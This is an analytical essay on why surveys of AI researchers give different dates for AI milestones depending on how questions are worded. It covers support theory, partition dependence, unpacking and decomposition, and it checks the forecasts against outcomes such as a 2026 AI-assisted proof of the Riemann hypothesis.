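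A defender of the theory could reply that "by 2043" is also a packed description, because it covers many years and many ways for the milestone to arrive. But the same periods lie on either side of 2043 in both formats, so the defender would have to explain why "by 2043" loses more support in one of them. The difference in wording might explain it. Support theory describes how people assign a probability to a hypothesis, but offers little explanation of how they choose a year to match a probability. The assumption that they weigh both sides equally when choosing a year could be wrong.

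The revised equation from the research on obscure rivers predicts a shift in the right direction, because its doubt term lowers the probability of whichever hypothesis the question names. But to lower 50% to 30%, the doubt would have to be a third larger than the support for either side. People asked whether the milestone will take *longer* than 20 years should then also answer 30%, so the two answers would sum to only 60%. That seems like a lot of doubt for experts in the field, though a survey could easily test this by asking half its respondents the opposite question.

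### Equal shares of the future

Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options given, is another possible explanation. Fixed-years questions about 10, 20 and 50 years divide the future into four periods, the last of which includes "never". If forecasters gave each period a 25% chance, they would put the chance of a milestone at 25% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 50. The 50% year would then be 20 years away for every milestone.

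For a milestone that people expect sooner than that, an even spread should make the fixed-years date later, as it was for retail salespeople. For a more distant milestone, it should make the date earlier. The answers about all jobs contradict this. Respondents who gave their own years put a 50% chance of that milestone 70 years away, so the four periods should have pulled the other group's probabilities up towards 25%, 50% and 75%, but that group's median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%.

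The all-tasks answers don't fit this explanation either. Equal shares would still give 25%, 50% and 75% for 10, 20 and 40 years, but the fixed-probabilities answers already imply 23%, 50% and 77%, so a pull towards equal shares should have changed almost nothing. An even spread could move the aggregate date from 17 years to at most 20, not to 34.

A pull towards equal shares might help explain the survey on subjective experience. That survey asked about 2024, 2034 and 2100, so equal shares would put the 50% year at 2034, well before the 2050 that researchers gave in the other format. The pull could have offset whatever makes fixed-years dates later in the other surveys. But the median researcher gave only a 1% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, far below the 25% that equal shares would give, so the pull can't have been strong for that period.

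AI researchers may know too much about the subject to rely on an even spread of probability. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found partition dependence for continuous quantities as well as separate events, and found that it weakened as people knew more about the subject. But even leading experts in decision analysis showed some partition dependence.

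### When adjacent periods add up

Doctors who separately judged a patient's chances of dying in each of four periods gave probabilities that summed to 164%. If a survey asked different researchers about the 2030s, the 2040s and so on, their probabilities could also total more than 100%. The AI surveys ask for cumulative probabilities instead, and a result about continuous quantities suggests why that might work better.

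Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a belief that all the listed possibilities are equally likely. If a question offers *n* possibilities and *S* is the event's share of the support, a simple version is:

$$P=\lambda S+\frac{1-\lambda}{n}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to support. A question about whether a milestone will arrive by a certain year has two possibilities, so the last term is (1 − λ)/2. If λ is 0.7, 15 percentage points of every answer are the same whatever the milestone is.

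Suppose the support for arrival is 20% within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 70% within 50. The cumulative answers would be 29%, 43% and 64%. We can find the probability of arrival during a given period either by asking about it directly or by subtracting one cumulative answer from another.

| Period | Share of support | Judged directly | Difference between cumulative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 years away | 20% | 29% | 14% |
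| 20 to 50 years away | 30% | 36% | 21% |
| 10 to 50 years away | 50% | 50% | 35% |

The direct judgments of the two shorter periods sum to 65%, more than the 50% for the whole. But the differences between cumulative answers add up, a property called interior additivity, because each answer contains the same 15 points and subtraction removes them. Subtraction also preserves the relative sizes of the two periods, since 14 to 21 is the same ratio as 20 to 30.

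The property holds only for interior periods. The 15 points remain in the periods at either end, so the next 10 years get 29% instead of 20%, and the period beyond 50 years gets 36% instead of 30%. If AI researchers judge this way, their survey answers put too much probability on the very near and very distant future, and too little on the decades between. A survey could measure the distortion by also asking directly about one interior period. In the example, the direct answer for 10 to 20 years exceeds the difference by 15 points, which is the amount to correct for.

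But this correction wouldn't change the 50% year, so it can't turn 17 years into 34. When an event has half the support, the equation gives it 50% whatever the value of λ, as does the simple model of random error. The pull flattens the curve around its midpoint, which fits the survey on subjective experience and AI Impacts' observation that the fixed-years curves from 2016 are a little flatter.

The answers about all jobs also show little sign of such a pull. If λ were 0.7, nobody would give a probability below 15%, but at least half of those who answered the fixed-years question gave a 0% chance within 10 years. For them, λ would have to be 1, which means no pull.

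### "Never" and the first answer

The words "in how many years" may lead people to assume the milestone will eventually arrive. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys could answer "never", but they had to think of it and type it in. Someone asked for a probability can express the same doubt with a lower number.

This fits the all-tasks answers well. Suppose researchers think there is a 35% chance that machines will never do every task, but overlook it when asked for a year. Multiplying the probabilities implied by the fixed-probabilities format by 0.65 gives 15%, 33% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years, compared with median fixed-years answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. Support theory could accommodate this because, under the theory, a possibility loses support when the question doesn't bring it to mind.

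The survey on subjective experience counts against the idea that people forecast earlier dates because they overlook "never". Its fixed-probabilities format didn't allow "never" as an answer, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made those forecasts too early. When asked directly, the researchers gave "never" an average probability of 29%, so leaving it out should have changed their dates a lot, but the survey found no significant difference. However, the median probability was only 10%, so at least half of the researchers may have had little to overlook.

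People may also anchor on their first answer. If they answer in order, those given fixed-years questions start with a low probability for the next 10 years and may raise it too little for 20 and 40 years. Those given fixed-probabilities questions start with a short time for a 10% chance and may extend it too little for 50% and 90%. Both errors would widen the gap between the formats in the direction the surveys found. But anchoring wouldn't explain why the first answers already differ, with a 10% chance 10 years away in the fixed-years format and 5 years away in the fixed-probabilities format.

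A survey could distinguish between several of these explanations by varying the years in the fixed-years format. Half the respondents would give probabilities for 5, 10 and 20 years, and half for 20, 50 and 100. Coherent forecasters would give the same average probability for 20 years in both groups. If respondents instead spread probability evenly across the time intervals, the first group would answer 75% and the second 25%. Anchoring predicts a lower answer in the first group, because those respondents would reach the 20-year question after giving two lower numbers. Support theory predicts no difference if people treat the three questions separately. It also predicts that adding the words "rather than in the 2050s, in some later decade, or never" to a question about 2043 would lower the answer and make the forecast date later.

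## Is the more detailed description the more accurate one?

Support theory doesn't predict which of two descriptions of an event will lead to the more accurate answer. Nick Beckstead pointed out this gap in an online discussion about AI. He asked whether to speak of an "unpacking fallacy" or a "failure to unpack fallacy".

The discussion began in June 2013 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that slower growth might improve the odds of "friendly AI", AI that is good for humanity. He reasoned that building dangerous AI is easier to divide among many people than making AI safe, which requires a long sequence of insights that extra researchers can't speed up much.

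Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, broke this argument into five claims, including that nothing affects the future more than whether AI is friendly, and that a 1% boost to the economy this year would noticeably affect how AI research proceeds. He thought each claim had at most a 50% chance of being true, and that there was less than a 1% chance that all five were true.

Yudkowsky replied that people who have heard of the conjunction fallacy can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough things that must happen first. Someone could have done this with the moon landing, but some of the listed steps would have turned out to be unnecessary, and the list would have left out other ways of getting there.

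His own odds were at least 5 to 1 for the first claim, at least 2 to 1 for two others together, and at least 10 to 1 for the last. He thought the remaining claim didn't matter. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives at least 50%, whereas five independent claims at 50% each give 3%, so most of the disagreement was about the individual steps. But small errors do build up over a long list. If each of five steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 59% chance. Someone who puts each step at 80% gets 33%.

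Christiano denied that this was a fallacy. He argued that a detailed story about the future is usually unlikely, but so were most events that did happen, just as a winning lottery number was unlikely before the draw. Another participant quoted the report of Project Cyclops, a study of how to search for extraterrestrial life. According to the passage, any particular person had a tiny chance of being born, because all of their ancestors had to meet. But if those ancestors had met other people, a very similar generation would have existed instead.

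An AI milestone is more like the generation than the lottery number, because any route to it counts. Listing the steps on one route makes the milestone look too unlikely unless someone adds the other routes. The list of occupations in the AI surveys is different, because every occupation on it is a requirement.

Chris Hallquist then spent a few hours reviewing the psychology and found no study of the effect Yudkowsky had described. Most of the experiments unpacked an event into alternatives joined by "or", not requirements joined by "and". Hallquist's summary confuses the two at one point, attributing a result about "explicit conjunctions" to Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 paper, which is about explicit disjunctions. He also mentioned a 2003 experiment by Van Boven and Epley, in which people wanted to punish an oil refinery more for its pollution when the description listed asthma and two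 cancers as well as "all varieties of respiratory diseases". But there is no correct punishment to compare their answers with, so the experiment can't show which description led to better judgments. Beckstead's question was a reply to this review.

### Closer to the truth, and further from it

Unpacking could make a judgment more accurate by adding possibilities that people had neglected, or less accurate by inflating the probability of whatever the question mentions.

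Hallquist describes a clear case of inflation from Tversky and Koehler's original paper. People took the last digit of their phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. The answers for the different digits added up to more than 100%, so at least some were too high. The participants can't have taken the number as a hint from the experimenters, because it came from their own phone numbers.

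The same paper's experiment on causes of death shows both effects, because the true percentages are available from official statistics.

| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of three separate parts | Actual share (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Judging the parts separately made the total for natural causes more accurate and the total for unnatural causes less accurate. The average error was 29 percentage points for the whole categories and 32 for the sums of their parts, so neither approach was much better overall.

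If unpacking raises an answer from *p* to *q*, the new answer is closer to the truth only if the true value is above the halfway point:

$$\text{truth} > \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The midpoint between the two answers was 65.5% for natural causes, well below the true figure, and 42.5% for unnatural causes, far above the true figure. Unpacking therefore helps when the original answer was clearly too low, but we can't tell from the two answers alone whether it was.

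Inconsistent forecasts can show the minimum size of the error. If the all-tasks and all-jobs milestones are the same event, the 2023 forecasts put that event in both 2047 and 2116. Whenever it happens, at least one of those dates will be wrong by more than 34 years.

### Estimating a number from its parts

Forecasting researchers have tested a related method, in which people estimate the parts of an unknown quantity and then combine them by arithmetic. For example, someone could estimate how much milk a country drinks in a year by multiplying its population by the amount an average person drinks.

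In 1975, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon divided 151 people into two groups. One group answered questions directly, and the other answered the same questions broken into parts. The second group was more accurate, especially on subjects the participants knew little about.

In 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong studied when breaking an estimation problem into parts improves accuracy. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that this decomposition helped with nine problems whose answers were extreme and very uncertain, but not with six others. They then ran experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often made the other estimates worse.

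One likely reason is that people sometimes know the parts much better than the whole. Suppose an estimate is the product of *k* parts, and the percentage errors in the parts are modest, independent and about equally large. The typical error in the product is then about √*k* times the typical error in one part. With four parts, decomposition helps only if people know each part more than twice as accurately as the whole. If all the errors are in the same direction, they add up, and people must know each part more than four times as accurately.

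The dates of AI milestones are uncertain, which should favour decomposition. But AI researchers' estimates of when machines will be able to do a surgeon's job are probably not much more accurate than their estimates of when machines will be able to do everything. The surveys also leave respondents to mentally combine the dates for separate jobs.

Unpacking has a better record with time estimates for everyday tasks. In three of Kruger and Evans's experiments, on formatting documents and preparing food, people who listed the steps first underestimated the time less. The benefit was larger for tasks with more parts. These people started out too optimistic, so a change that lengthened their estimates was likely to help. Huang found no such benefit in an experiment with to-do lists, and some of Tetlock's political experts became less accurate after judging detailed scenarios.

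If AI researchers are also too optimistic, listing difficult jobs should improve their forecasts. If they are too pessimistic, it should make them worse.

### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has now reached some of the milestones in the surveys, possibly including solving an open mathematics problem, which the 2023 respondents expected around 2050. Grace and colleagues specified that the AI would get a list of problems and "solve one without more input from humans".

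On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. He produced it with Claude, the company's AI model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

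It is less clear whether this meets the survey's wording. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres's summary of the coverage mentions months of repeated, expert-guided work, which is a lot of human input. But Torres also writes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt, so AI doesn't always need this much help.

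The survey's definition of "feasible" also allows a lab a year to get the task working. AI may therefore have met that definition already, if a lab could remove the need for Alpöge's guidance by late 2027. Even if that takes five more years, the 2050 date will have been almost two decades too late.

Many forecasters with far more recent information made the same kind of error. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that a week before the full proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The forecasters' question named one problem, while the survey's covered a list, so the late dates don't seem to come from one poorly chosen description.

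### Other milestones, early and late

The same survey asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. Respondents expected this around 2045. OpenAI's 377 results suggest that AI is much closer to this than respondents expected, but the survey's definition also requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself. If people chose the problems, AI has met only part of that definition.

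Another task was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. Respondents put this about 34 years away in 2016, but by 2023 they expected it within ten years. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the top human score was 90.

The opposite happened with folding laundry. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that within about six years a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee. No machine could do so in 2022.

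| Task | Survey | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2023 | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved in 2026, with human guidance |
| Routinely prove theorems for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Partly reached by 2026 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2016 | 2050 | Reached by 2025 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2023 | By 2033 | Reached by 2025 |
| Fold laundry like a store employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not reached by that date |

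These examples can't show that the surveys' dates are usually too late. Only three years have passed since the 2023 survey, so any task it dated after 2026 that has already arrived must have arrived early. A task due in 2040 that arrives in 2060 won't count as late until after 2040.

Respondents also gave early arrival some probability. On an exponential curve with a 50% chance after 27 years, an open problem had a 7% chance of being solved within three years. The three-year chances for the six tasks with 50% dates more than ten years away add up to 0.7, so a well-calibrated forecaster would have expected about one of them to arrive by now. Two early arrivals in mathematics wouldn't be much stronger evidence than one, because the same advances in AI probably produced both.

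### Why the mathematics date was late

Respondents may have neglected the possibility that a machine able to do everything would solve the problem, but Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while machines still couldn't do every task.

Reminding respondents of that route would probably have moved their forecast only three to five years earlier, leaving it about two decades too late. They probably underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, and no rewording of the question would have corrected that.

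Here the longer description would have been slightly more accurate, but any other change that made the date earlier would have helped too. The same problem will arise with the two big milestones. If machines can do every task and every job by 2035, the all-tasks forecast will have been 12 years too late and the all-jobs forecast 81 years too late. The all-tasks question, which didn't list jobs, would then look better even if respondents had good reasons to consider hard jobs and were wrong only about the speed of progress. The all-jobs forecast will be closer only if both milestones arrive after about 2081, halfway between the two forecasts.

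### Scoring two versions of a question

A fair comparison needs many tasks, with respondents randomly assigned to different versions of the same questions. The 2023 survey did this for its two question formats. Grace and colleagues wrote that they didn't know which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. Researchers could now use the anonymised answers to begin to find out which is more accurate.

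Suppose the curves from the fixed-probabilities format gave each task in some group a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and those from the fixed-years format gave each a 10% chance. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task has arrived and 0 if it hasn't, so a lower score is better. For a task that has arrived, the fixed-probabilities format scores 0.64 and the fixed-years format 0.81. For one that hasn't, they score 0.04 and 0.01. The fixed-probabilities format therefore gets the better average if more than 15% of the tasks have arrived, which is again halfway between the two answers.

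The scoring has to include tasks that AI still can't do, or the format that produces earlier dates will automatically look more accurate. To answer Beckstead's question, a survey would also have to randomise the level of detail, for example by listing the routes to a milestone for a random half of the respondents. Asking about tasks expected within two or three years would give an answer soonest.
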